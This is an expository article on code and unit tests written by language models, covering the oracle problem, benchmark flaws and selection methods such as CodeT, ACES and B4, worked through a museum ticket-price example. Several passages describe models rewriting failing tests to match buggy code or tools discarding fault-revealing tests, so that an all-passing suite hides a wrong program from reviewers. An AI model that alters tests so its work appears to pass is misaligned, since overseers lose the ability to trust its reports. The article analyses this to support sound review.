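# Code Written by Language Models and Delivered with Its Own Unit Tests

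## Programs, tests and expected results

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one function on a chosen input and checks the result. Programmers write unit tests to find mistakes in new code, and keep the tests to catch later changes that break it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can turn a description in ordinary English into a program and write unit tests for it. The person who asked for the program then receives the code, a file of tests, and often a message that every test passes. That message is reassuring only if the tests, which a language model also wrote, are good.

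### One function and three tests

Suppose a museum wants a function that gives the price of a ticket. The description reads: admission is free up to and including age 12 and costs 10 after that. A language model delivers this:

```python
def fee(age):
    if age < 12:
        return 0
    return 10
```

The function is wrong only at age 12. The model wrote "less than" where the description calls for "less than or equal to", so a twelve-year-old pays 10. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the study text for a professional certificate in software testing, recommends testing the values at the edges of a range because developers are more likely to make mistakes there. For `fee`, those values are 12 and 13.

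A unit test of this function needs an input, a run and an expected result, meaning the output that the program should give according to the test. In the programming language Python, one line can hold all of that:

```python
assert fee(12) == 0
```

The line runs the function on 12 and compares the result with 0. If the two are equal, the test passes; otherwise, Python raises an error and the test fails. Programmers call such a check an assertion. A test suite is a set of tests to run together; the Python documentation's *unittest* page defines it in much the same way.

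Here are three tests that somebody might deliver with the museum's function.

| Test | Source of the expected result | On the delivered function | On a correct function |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fee(12) == 0` | the description | fails | passes |
| `fee(12) == 10` | the delivered code | passes | fails |
| `fee(30) == 10` | either one | passes | passes |

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) name these outcomes in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. In their terms, `fee(12) == 0` is fault-revealing, `fee(12) == 10` is fault-enforcing (it will fail once someone corrects the function), and `fee(30) == 10` is weak. A suite made of the fault-enforcing test and the weak one passes in full even though the program is wrong, as does a suite of fifty tests for ages 13 to 62.

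### Where the right answer comes from

Somebody or something has to supply the expected result in a unit test. Researchers use the word "oracle" for whatever determines whether a program's behaviour is right. The term dates from work by William Howden in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues. In a unit test, the oracle is usually an assertion that contains the expected result.

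Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate the difficulty with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns false for 1900, it is correct, because a year that ends a century is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. But the tester has to know this from somewhere other than the program. For most real programs nobody has the right answers ready, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Testers call this the oracle problem, the difficulty of finding a dependable way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Barr and colleagues define an ideal oracle, the "ground truth", that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. Real oracles cover only some behaviours, and they can accept wrong behaviour or reject right behaviour. When no automatic source can provide the answer, a person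 has to decide.

Language models also have more trouble with expected results than with inputs. *Nexus* (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that is old by now, write unit tests from the descriptions in seven collections of programming problems, and traced each wrong test by hand to its cause. On the collection called HumanEval, 88.89% of the wrong tests had a wrong expected result and 11.11% had a bad input. Expected results accounted for roughly 80% or more of the errors on the other collections too. These percentages don't measure how often the model wrote a wrong test, and a stronger model would presumably write fewer, but choosing a useful input is still easier than working out the correct result.

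What counts as right depends on three things that often differ. The intended behaviour is what the person who asked for the program wants it to do, whether written down or not. The written description is the part of that intention the person managed to put into words. The actual behaviour is what the code does when it runs. In the museum's case, the description matches the intention, and the code differs from both. But if the museum's real rule was "free under 12" and somebody typed it up wrongly, the delivered function does what the museum wanted and `fee(12) == 0` is the wrong test. In the ISTQB syllabus for professional testers, verification compares a program with its stated requirements, while validation compares it with what its users need. Tests written from the description help with validation only to the extent that the description is right.

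More often, the description leaves some cases unspecified. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, quote a problem that asks for a function returning true if a string contains "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The string "aa_bb" clearly qualifies. The problem's official solution rejects "aa_bb_cc" because its author had exactly two sequences in mind, but a careful reader could decide that it qualifies too. The museum's description also doesn't specify what `fee(-3)` should do.

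### Hidden tests and pass@1

Researchers who measure how often models write correct programs need an oracle too. They usually run each program against tests kept hidden from the model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early and influential example, HumanEval, which has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem.

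The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which the one program chosen passes the hidden tests. It is a special case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues have the model write n programs for a problem, count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

which they then average over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random all fail. For k = 1 the formula shrinks to c/n. If 50 of 200 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@2 is about 0.44.

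A high score at large k overstates how useful a model is, because an ordinary user does not have the hidden tests needed to pick out a program that passes. One of the 2021 models solved 37.7% of the problems with a single program. When it wrote 100 programs per problem, at least one passed for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability, the chosen program passed for 44.5%. Much of the interest in tests that a model writes for itself comes from the gap between 44.5% and 77.5%.

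Hidden tests are also fallible, sometimes because there are too few of them. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added tests to HumanEval, and pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) cites an audit that found that the official tests of AtCoder, a programming-contest site, accepted large numbers of buggy programs. *TestJack* (2026) assumes that a benchmark's tests normally check only part of what the task description requires.

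Tests can also check for things the description doesn't mention. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that, of 138 problems audited, at least 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. OpenAI picked problems that one of its models had often failed, so the rate across the whole set is probably much lower. *CodeAssay* (2026) reports that repairing the descriptions and tests in its own benchmark and grading the same programs again changed 9.0% of the 1,890 verdicts, 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass.

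Researchers count some programs as wrong only because they fail a requirement that the model was never given. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, collected 110 programs that passed the tests visible to the model that wrote them but failed the hidden ones, then had other models review them. Reviewers from three groups of models all missed 57 of the programs. Two model raters later judged that the task description did not determine the value the hidden tests required in 44 of those 57 cases. This evidence is tentative because models did the rating and Dong had not planned the analysis in advance. Even so, "correct" in experiments of this kind means that a program passed the hidden tests, which is close to, but not the same as, doing what somebody wanted.

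### Three ways of producing code with tests

The quality of the tests in a package depends a great deal on what their author was looking at.

A person or a model can write the tests from the description before any code exists. Programmers call this test-driven development, though Chen and colleagues remark that few organisations practise it in full. The expected result for age 12 is then 0, because it comes from the words "up to and including age 12", and the delivered function fails when the suite is run. The tests also stay valid if somebody rewrites the function, as long as the museum's rule stays the same.

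Alternatively, a model can write the code and the tests in separate requests, using the same description for both. Fakhoury and colleagues do this in their system TiCoder. To get tests, they give the model the description and the function's header with an empty body, followed by an unfinished assertion to complete. The model cannot copy a mistake from code it has not seen, but it can make the same mistake twice. If it takes "up to" to mean "below" both times, it will write `age < 12` in the code and `fee(12) == 10` in the test, and the program will pass the test.

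The remaining way is to write the tests after reading the code, which is standard in research. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, reviewed studies that evaluate models as test writers and found that every one gave the model the code under test as its main input. Only one study considered that this code might already contain a bug. Writing tests from the code suits regression testing, where a developer trusts the present code and wants a warning if a later change alters what it does, but it is much less suited to finding out whether the present code is right. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, criticize existing test generators for mostly asserting what the code already does, which leaves the oracle problem unsolved.

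The way these tools handle failing tests makes the problem worse. As Charoosaei and colleagues describe it, the model writes a test, runs it, and revises it until it passes on the code at hand, and the tool discards tests that never pass. In the museum example, the test `fee(12) == 0` fails, so either the model changes the 0 to a 10 or the tool discards the test. In both cases, the suite loses the one test that could have exposed the fault, and all the remaining tests pass.

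A model may also write a test such as `fee(12) == 0` before the code, see it fail, and then change the expected result to match what the function returns. The test then comes from the code, even though it was written first. Human programmers face the same temptation, and the Python documentation recommends keeping tests in a separate file partly because there is then "less temptation to change test code to fit the code it tests".

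The finished file may not show where an expected result came from. The line `fee(12) == 10` looks the same whether the model misread the description or copied the number from the program's output. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one could cite to justify any given oracle. A sentence in the description supports `fee(12) == 0`, but only the code supports `fee(12) == 10`, and the test is meant to check whether that code is right.

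### What a reviewer could do with the tests

This matters most when the reviewer knows less about programming than the author. Ma (2026) observes in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* that the oracle problem is becoming more pressing as non-experts rely on AI-generated code that they cannot reliably check. The museum's manager may not read Python or know whether `<` or `<=` belongs in the second line, but does know what a twelve-year-old should pay. The manager can therefore check a test that gives the expected ticket price without having to judge the code. TiCoder works on the same principle. It shows the user one proposed input and output at a time, asks whether they fit what the user wants, and discards programs that conflict with the answer. If this worked in general, people could oversee programs they could not write or fully read, including programs from models much better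 at coding than they are.

Checking a function by its tests works only if the tests are both correct and informative. `fee(30) == 10` is correct, but confirming it tells a reviewer nothing about the boundary. `fee(12) == 10` tests the boundary but expects the wrong answer. The wrong test may still be more useful to a manager who reads it, because it shows the age 12 next to the price 10. A manager who sees only that all the tests passed doesn't see that pairing, and may trust the function more than before.

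The museum example is also easy because anyone can work out the price of a ticket. If the function computes the load on a bridge, the reviewer may be no more able to supply the expected result than to write the program. Fakhoury and colleagues concede that their approach may not work where users cannot judge the tests.

A program that arrives with its own tests raises two questions. The first is what the tests show about the program, given how the model produced them. The second is whether the tests help reviewers, human or machine, catch a wrong program or make them more likely to accept it.

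## Choosing a program by agreement between generated code and generated tests

A model that writes the same function a hundred times often gets it right at least once, but somebody still has to choose which version to deliver without the hidden tests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, proposed a substitute: the model also writes tests, and the programs and tests then vouch for each other. (The team worked at Microsoft, and this is Bei Chen, not the Mark Chen who led the HumanEval paper.)

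### How CodeT works

CodeT uses one prompt for programs and another for tests. The program prompt contains the description and the function's header, and the model writes the body. The test prompt, which is much the same as TiCoder's, contains the description and header with `pass`, Python's "do nothing" statement, as the body, then a comment about checking the function's correctness and the word `assert`. The model continues with an input and an expected result, such as `fee(30) == 10`. Chen's team also deleted the worked examples from the descriptions, because the model could have copied them as tests.

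The team ran both prompts many times, with enough randomness that the answers differed. On HumanEval, they generated 100 programs and 100 batches of tests per problem, and kept the first five usable assertions from each batch. For code-davinci-002, the strongest model they tried, this came to about 390 tests per problem.

The computer then runs every program on every test and stops any run that lasts longer than a tenth of a second. The results fill a passing matrix, with a row for each program, a column for each test, and a 1 wherever the program passes. Programs with identical rows form a group. A group's score is the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass, and CodeT delivers any program from the group with the highest score. This rule is called dual execution agreement. It is based on RANSAC, a 1981 method for fitting a model to noisy data. RANSAC repeatedly fits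 a model to a few data points, counts how many other points fit it, and keeps the model with the most support.

### A worked example

Suppose the model writes four programs and five tests for the museum's ticket function. The function should charge nothing for visitors aged 12 or younger and 10 for older visitors. Only the first three tests are correct.

| Program | 1: `fee(12) == 0` | 2: `fee(5) == 0` | 3: `fee(30) == 10` | 4: `fee(12) == 10` | 5: `fee(12) > fee(11)` | Tests passed |
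|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: free if `age <= 12` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2: free if `age < 13` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3: free if `age < 12` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4: always 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

CodeT gives programs 1 and 2 a joint score of 2 × 3 = 6, program 3 a score of 1 × 4 = 4, and program 4 a score of 1 × 2 = 2. It therefore delivers program 1 or 2, both of which are correct. The more obvious rule, delivering the program that passes the most tests, would pick program 3. That program overcharges twelve-year-olds, but it passes both wrong tests because they contain the same misreading.

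The number of programs counts as evidence because correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones can fail in many different ways. This reasoning holds only if the mistakes are independent, an assumption the next section examines. For example, if the model had written program 3 three times, its group would have scored 12 and won.

Chen and colleagues report a real case much like the museum's. A HumanEval problem asks whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. One group of 30 programs wrongly handled numbers equal to the threshold but still passed 226 tests. The correct group passed only 218 tests but had 61 programs, so CodeT chose it.

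The experiments used a slightly different score, the number of tests times the square root of the number of programs. The team reasoned that one program passing five tests is probably a better choice than five programs that agree with each other and pass one. In the museum's matrix the scores become 4.24, 4 and 2, so the choice stays the same, but narrowly. The square root helps when a model keeps producing the same lazy program. With four copies of program 4, the plain product would be 4 × 2 = 8, and the lazy program would be chosen. With the square root, its group scores 4, which is still below the correct group's 4.24.

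### Agreement between programs alone

Two other methods from 2022 look for agreement among programs without using expected results, which is attractive because models often get those results wrong. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, runs the programs on generated inputs, groups those that give the same outputs, and favours the largest groups. MBR-Exec picks the program whose behaviour agrees best with that of the others.

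But a large group of programs may agree on wrong outputs. When Chen and colleagues reimplemented AlphaCode's grouping step, programs that returned nothing, zero or an empty string for every input formed one large group. CodeT ranks such programs low because they pass few tests. On HumanEval with code-davinci-002, the reimplementation reached a pass@1 of 55.1%, compared with 65.8% for CodeT.

The CodeT paper also reports results for each half of the score separately. With the same model, ranking groups by size alone gave 55.9%, and ranking them by tests passed alone gave 58.4%. Code-cushman-001, a weaker model, solved 33.5% of the problems with a single program and 44.5% with CodeT. Ranking by tests passed alone lowered that model's score to 29.9%, below its single-program result, so its tests helped only when combined with agreement among its programs.

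### What CodeT achieved, and where it failed

CodeT's 2022 results are modest beside those of current models. With code-davinci-002, it raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. On MBPP, another collection of short Python problems, pass@1 rose from 58.1% to 67.7%. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, it rose from 0.7% to only 2.1%, although the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and at least one was correct for 13.9% of the problems.

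In a further experiment on CodeContests, the team added one genuine input-output example to each problem description and discarded every program that failed it. This filter alone gave a pass@1 of 9.9%, while running CodeT on the surviving programs gave 9.6%. So on these hard problems, one example known to be correct helped more than all the tests the model wrote. On the introductory problems of a fourth collection, APPS, the generated tests still helped after such a filter, raising pass@1 from 43.6% to 49.6%.

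Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to the quality of the tests. They counted a test as correct if the benchmark's official solution passes it, and as "toxic" if the official solution fails it but at least one generated program passes it, like tests 4 and 5 in the museum's matrix. An incorrect test that every program fails is harmless because it adds nothing to any group's score, but a toxic test raises the score of a wrong program's group. The Codex models (the family that includes code-davinci-002) wrote more accurate and less toxic tests than the two open models in the study, InCoder and CodeGen.

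InCoder's pass@1 on MBPP rose from 34.4% to 50.3% when CodeT used tests from code-davinci-002 instead of InCoder's own, with InCoder still writing all the programs. InCoder had already written correct programs that CodeT failed to pick out using InCoder's tests. CodeT also doesn't need many tests if they are good. With at most ten per problem, code-davinci-002 still gained 9.5 points on HumanEval.

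For code-cushman-001, 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems had a correct program in the pool that CodeT didn't choose. The team attributed about 20% of these cases to ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases, missing import statements and similar issues. In the rest, the model had misunderstood the problem. For one problem, the program had to check whether the length of a string is a prime number. Twenty programs wrongly treated 1 as prime and passed 205 tests. The nine correct programs passed 222 tests, but CodeT didn't choose them because there were fewer of them.

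### Comparisons from 2026

Researchers now use CodeT mainly as a baseline for newer methods, but it still improves results. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, applied it in 58 combinations of model and benchmark and found a median gain of 7.3 percentage points over a single program; the middle half of the gains ranged from 3.3 to 11.4 points. On all four benchmarks, a compressed 7-billion-parameter model that wrote 50 programs and its own tests either beat a single attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model or came within 3.2 points of it.

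Tests from outside the model are better for choosing a program than the model's own tests. On BigCodeBench, whose problems use many software libraries, the uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.9% with one program, 56.2% with CodeT, and 67.8% when selection used some of the benchmark's own tests. Stronger models can gain very little from CodeT. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 85.1% to 85.7% on HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with extra hidden tests.

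Galanti and colleagues also traced the remaining errors to three causes, using 500 programs per problem. First, CodeT may choose the wrong row of the passing matrix when a better one is available, which lost between 4.3 and 7.7 points depending on the benchmark. A better scoring rule helps only with this kind of error. Second, a correct and an incorrect program may have identical rows, so no rule that uses only the matrix can separate them. The loss from these ties was larger, between 5.4 and 18.6 points, and BigCodeBench was the clearest example. Third, there may be no correct program to choose, which was the case for 57% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems.

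People have nonetheless found better scoring rules. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several on the same pool of about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Rule for choosing | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single program) | 68.4 | 58.8 | 66.8 |
| MBR-Exec | 73.0 | 62.1 | 70.8 |
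| CodeT | 78.1 | 67.9 | 71.9 |
| Most tests passed | 80.5 | 69.5 | 68.6 |
| ACES (stronger version) | 84.2 | 74.4 | 72.4 |

Counting passed tests, which did badly with code-cushman-001, beats CodeT here on two of the three benchmarks. The most likely reason is that GPT-3.5-Turbo writes better tests than the weaker models of 2022, so there are fewer test errors for agreement among programs to correct.

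ACES gives the tests unequal weights. A useful test is one that correct programs pass more often than wrong ones, so the quantity of interest for each test is

δ = (share of correct programs that pass) − (share of wrong programs that pass).

Computing δ directly requires knowing which programs are correct. ACES instead estimates it by setting one test aside, ranking the programs by the remaining tests, and checking whether programs that pass the set-aside test rank higher than those that fail it. Sun and colleagues prove that the agreement between the test and the ranking exceeds chance, on average, by an amount proportional to δ, provided the remaining tests rank correct programs above wrong ones more often than not.

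That condition fails in the museum's matrix, where the five tests have δ values of 1, 0.5, 0, −1 and −0.5, which average zero. The simpler version of ACES gives `fee(12) == 0` no weight, because the programs that pass it do poorly on the other tests, and it chooses program 3. Four programs are far too few for a method meant for hundreds, but the example shows that ACES depends on the tests being right on the whole. The paper's results on MBPP fit this. In the 52 problems where the average δ was zero or below, even the stronger version chose a correct program only 16 times.

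Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, object to a different part of CodeT, the requirement that grouped programs have identical rows. If two correct programs differ on one odd test, they land in separate groups and neither adds to the other's score. Their "soft" version gives partial credit for agreement, based on the share of tests on which two programs get the same result. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on a set of quantum-programming problems, a randomly chosen program was right 42.0% of the time. CodeT reached 51.3%, and both soft CodeT and counting passed tests reached 54.1%. On the hard part of BigCodeBench, ordinary CodeT improved the same model's result only from 37.2% to 37.3%.

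Because every program is run on every test, generating ten times as many of each means a hundred times as many runs. Menet and colleagues found that after ten rounds of generation, running the programs on the tests was beginning to cost more than writing them with a very large model.

### Comparing programs without tests

Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, use no generated tests and instead compare the programs with each other using symbolic execution. A symbolic engine treats the input as an unknown, rather than a particular number, and works out the conditions under which each line runs. A solver then searches for an input on which two programs behave differently. For programs 1 and 3 in the museum's matrix, it would find age 12. For programs 1 and 2 it would find nothing, because no whole number is above 12 and below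 13, so those two would be placed in the same group.

The method first discards programs that fail the examples in the problem statement. It then uses a solver to compare each remaining program with one representative of every existing group, spending at most 15 seconds on each search condition. If the solver finds no difference within that limit, the method treats the programs as equivalent, which can be a mistake. Finally, it returns the representative of the largest group.

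With ten programs per problem, averaged over seven models of 4 to 20 billion parameters, the results were as follows.

| Method | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| A single program | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| Symbolic partitioning without the example filter | 78.1% | 60.7% |
| Symbolic partitioning with the example filter | 82.6% | 64.7% |

In the second-to-last row, without the printed examples, the symbolic method does slightly worse than CodeT, which was not given those examples either. The win over CodeT that Cho and colleagues report in the last row therefore seems to come mostly from a few input-output pairs known to be right, as the advantage did on CodeContests in 2022. A fair comparison would give both methods the filter.

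The difference in running time is also smaller than the averages suggest. The symbolic method took about 21 minutes per model on HumanEval+ using an ordinary desktop processor, while writing CodeT's tests took an average of about 3.1 hours on an H100, an expensive data-centre chip. But two of the seven models, both from the Qwen family, account for nearly all of that average, at roughly 9 and 11 hours. The other five took between 14 and 50 minutes. On LiveCodeBench the gap was wider and more consistent. The symbolic method took 43 minutes, while CodeT averaged 11.4 hours and needed more than 4 hours even with the fastest model. However, the 43 minutes are elapsed time with many problems running in parallel, and the symbolic analysis took about 9 hours per model when the times for each problem are added up. It also takes longer as the number of programs grows, while CodeT writes its tests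 once, however many programs there are.

All the models in these comparisons are well behind the best of late 2026. The gains may not carry over to the strongest models, which have much less room for improvement on benchmarks of this kind.

### Using the chosen program to filter the tests

CodeT discards its tests once it has chosen a program. A developer who wants to deliver tests with the code can use the same matrix to choose tests instead. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called ConVerTest, which doesn't need a trusted program to start from.

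ConVerTest first tries to improve both the tests and the programs in the matrix. The model writes test outlines with inputs but no expected results, then completes each outline several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common completion. To produce each program, the model drafts a solution, writes questions about possible flaws in it, answers them, and revises the draft if the answers reveal a problem. ConVerTest then runs every program on every test and scores the groups with the square-root version of CodeT's rule. A program from the highest-scoring group becomes the reference, and ConVerTest keeps only the tests that this program passes. In the museum's matrix, program 1 would be the reference, so ConVerTest would discard tests 4 and 5 and keep the three correct tests.

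Taherkhani and colleagues count a test as valid if the benchmark's official solution passes it. On the hard part of BigCodeBench, filtering raised the share of valid tests from 51% to 90% for Gemma (a small open model from Google), from 72% to 86% for GPT-5 Mini, and from 76% to 91% for a large Qwen coding model. On LBPP, a set of 161 hand-written Python problems, the shares rose to between 84% and 88%. Across the six combinations of model and benchmark, the filter kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests, and code coverage fell by at most two percentage points. The team also sorted 100 invalid tests by cause, and the largest category, at 28%, was tests that expected behaviour nobody had asked for.

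These are large improvements, but between 9% and 16% of the remaining tests are still invalid. The official solution fails these tests, but ConVerTest kept them because the chosen program passes them. If the official solution is right, the chosen program is wrong on those inputs, and the tests are fault-enforcing. If program 3 had been chosen in the museum example, the filter would have thrown out `fee(12) == 0` and kept `fee(12) == 10`.

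If the chosen program is delivered with the tests that survived the filter, it passes all of them by construction, so the recipient can't tell from the passing suite whether the program is right.

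## When agreement is evidence and when it is a shared mistake

CodeT treats many programs passing the same tests as a sign that those programs are correct. This is good evidence if the programs agree because they are right, but misleading if the model misread the description in the same way each time.

### The argument from agreement

The reasoning behind CodeT has three premises. Chen and colleagues state the first two outright, and their way of grouping programs relies on the third.

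1. The model samples its programs and tests independently of one another.
2. Wrong programs are varied, so two of them rarely pass exactly the same tests by chance.
3. Right programs all behave alike.

If all of this holds, a large group of programs that pass many of the same tests is probably right, because wrong programs would have passed different tests from one another.

Programs sampled independently from a model can still share mistakes, because every run uses the same model and the same description. Wording that misleads the model once will probably mislead it again. Suppose a model always solves nine problems out of ten, and misreads the tenth in 80% of its attempts, always in the same way. Its overall error rate is 8%. Two programs for the same problem are both wrong 6.4% of the time, ten times the 0.64% expected if mistakes were independent. Taking the majority behaviour of a hundred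 programs slightly lowers accuracy, from 92% for a single program to about 90%, because the majority is almost always wrong on the tenth problem.

CodeT can work on average without full independence, as long as it selects programs that follow the right reading of most problems. Its gain on HumanEval suggests that it often does. This is less help to someone with a single program, who doesn't know whether CodeT selected the right reading for that problem.

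The claim that wrong programs vary has a similar weakness. In the museum's matrix, the two right programs together scored 6, and program 3, which overcharges twelve-year-olds, scored 4. If the model writes one more program with program 3's error, perhaps with `age <= 11` in place of `age < 12`, the wrong group has two programs that pass four tests. Its score rises from 4 to 8, and CodeT delivers a wrong program. The square-root version of the score gives the same result, by 5.66 to 4.24. The extra program shows that the model is prone to this misreading, but it adds no evidence about the museum's prices.

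The two wrong programs don't agree by chance, so they don't contradict the premise, but they show that it leaves out the most worrying kind of agreement. A misreading that has also got into the tests can win without being more common than the right reading, though it still has to be fairly common. That has happened here, where the wrong programs pass four tests and the right ones pass three.

Correct programs behave alike only on inputs that the description covers. The museum's description doesn't specify `fee(-3)`, so one acceptable program might return 0 and another might raise an error, and a test of that input would put them in separate groups. This split usually does less harm than a shared misreading because it reduces support for correct programs without adding any to a wrong one. A less strict measure of agreement can fix it.

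A scoring rule that uses only the matrix cannot be right in every case. Suppose the museum had wanted free admission only for children under 12. The same four programs and five tests would produce the same matrix, but program 3 would now be right, and the only wrong test would be `fee(12) == 0`. The rule would give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them. Choosing between the two cases requires an assumption about which mistakes are likely.

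### B4's probabilities

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) make those assumptions explicit in *B4*. (This Chen is Mouxiang Chen of Zhejiang University.) They assume that every program and every test is either right or wrong, and that four unknown probabilities produce the matrix.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θx | the chance that a program is right |
| θy | the chance that a test is right |
| θ1 | the chance that a wrong program passes a right test |
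| θ0 | the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test |

A right program needs no probability of its own, because it passes every right test and fails every wrong one.

The best choice is then the most probable assignment of "right" and "wrong" to all the programs and tests, given the matrix. By Bayes' theorem, an assignment's probability is proportional to its probability before we see the matrix, multiplied by the probability of that matrix if the assignment is true. Four programs and five tests have 2⁹ = 512 assignments, and a hundred of each have 2²⁰⁰, far too many to check. But most are impossible, because right programs must have identical rows and the right tests must be exactly the ones they pass. If programs with identical rows also get the same label, only one assignment per group remains, so the museum has three.

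The four probabilities are still unknown, so B4 averages over the values each might take, giving more weight to the plausible ones. With a convenient choice of weights, each average becomes a Beta function,

B(a, b) = ∫₀¹ tᵃ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹ dt,

which a computer can evaluate almost instantly. The score of a group is the product of four of them:

B(n1 + 1, m1 − n1 + 1) × B(n0 + 1, m0 − n0 + β) × B(nx + α, N − nx + 1) × B(ny + α, M − ny + 1).

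Here the group contains nx of the N programs and passes ny of the M tests. If the group is right, all the other programs are wrong. Pairing each wrong program with each right test gives m1 pairs, and the program passes the test in n1 of them. The same counts for the wrong tests are m0 and n0. The user sets α and β. A large α favours big groups that pass many tests, much as CodeT does. The user sets a large β if they believe that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests.

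The B4 paper works through a matrix identical to the museum's, with α and β both set to 10. The right pair scores 1.20 × 10⁻¹², program 3 scores 1.15 × 10⁻¹³, and program 4 scores 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁵. Only the ratios matter, and the right pair's score is about ten times program 3's.

With the extra copy of program 3, the same formula gives 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the right pair and 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the wrong one, so B4 now favours the wrong programs by about 38 to one. For the right pair to be correct, the wrong programs must have passed wrong tests in five out of six pairings, which is very improbable given β. When the same misreading appears in both programs and tests, B4 therefore counts that as strong evidence that the misreading is correct.

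### When pass counting and CodeT fail

Chen, Hong and colleagues also use their model to work out when simpler rules fail. One such rule is to deliver the program that passes the most tests. Its accuracy approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of correct tests grows, as long as wrong programs sometimes fail those tests. But if the tests stay fixed and the number of wrong programs grows, accuracy falls towards zero, because eventually some wrong program passes as many tests as the right ones do.

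CodeT copes better with large numbers of programs if the correct ones are common enough and pass enough tests relative to the wrong ones. Let p be the chance that the model writes a correct program, and q the chance that it writes one belonging to a particular wrong group. As the model writes more programs, the two groups' shares of the total approach p and q. CodeT then picks the correct group if p times the number of tests that group passes is larger than q times the number the wrong group passes. Otherwise, its chance of error approaches 100%.

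In the museum's case, a right program is chosen when 3p > 4q, where p is the share of programs that are right and q is the share that contain program 3's error. If p is 40% and q is 35%, the two sides are 1.2 and 1.4, so a wrong program is chosen even though right programs are more common, and generating more programs makes that outcome more certain. The square-root score, which protected CodeT from a lazy program in an earlier example, does worse here because it requires 3√p > 4√q, which means right programs must be about 1.8 times as common as programs with that error.

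The model underestimates how often q gets that large, because it calculates q by multiplying separate chances, one for each test. The B4 simulations used values based on real output from CodeGen, an older open language model: θx = 0.2, θ1 = 0.4 and θ0 = 0.1. With those values, the chance of a program with program 3's row is 0.8 × 0.4² × 0.6 × 0.1², or less than one in a thousand. But a single mistake in program 3, `<` in place of `<=`, produced all five results. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that similar wrong programs may pass and fail together, and that a misread problem can make wrong tests match wrong programs. They leave the dependence between programs to future research, and argue that assuming a low θ0 still does more good than harm despite misread problems.

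B4 still improved on CodeT in practice. On problems where the model wrote both right and wrong programs, B4's pass@1 was 6.1% to 7.5% higher in relative terms, depending on the settings. Where fewer than half the programs were right, it was 10.1% to 12.0% higher. The largest gain in this harder subset was on the APPS competition problems, where pass@1 rose from 16.0% to as much as 24.0%. But with Deepseek-Coder on HumanEval, B4 did slightly worse than CodeT in two of the three settings.

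The advantage may also have disappeared with newer models. Menet and colleagues compared B4 with counting passed tests, using programs and tests from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. Counting scored 35.4% to B4's 33.2% on the hard part of BigCodeBench, and 63.2% to 60.6% on quantum-programming problems. The two methods were level on LeetCode puzzles.

### Graded and exact agreement

Menet and colleagues argue for partial credit because the share of tests on which two programs agree is a less noisy signal than an exact match. Suppose two programs would agree on 90% of all the tests a model might write, and the model writes ten. The graded measure will usually be near 0.9. The exact measure is 1 if the programs agree on all ten, which happens about 35% of the time, and 0 otherwise, so whether they count as the same program depends largely on which ten tests the model happens to write.

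The usual way to express this is a signal-to-noise ratio, here the square of a measure's average divided by its variance. In the example it is 90 for the graded measure and about 0.5 for the exact one. Menet and colleagues prove that with m test suites the graded measure's ratio is always at least m² times as high. (Each test counts as a suite in the example, so the guaranteed factor is 100 and the actual one is about 168.)

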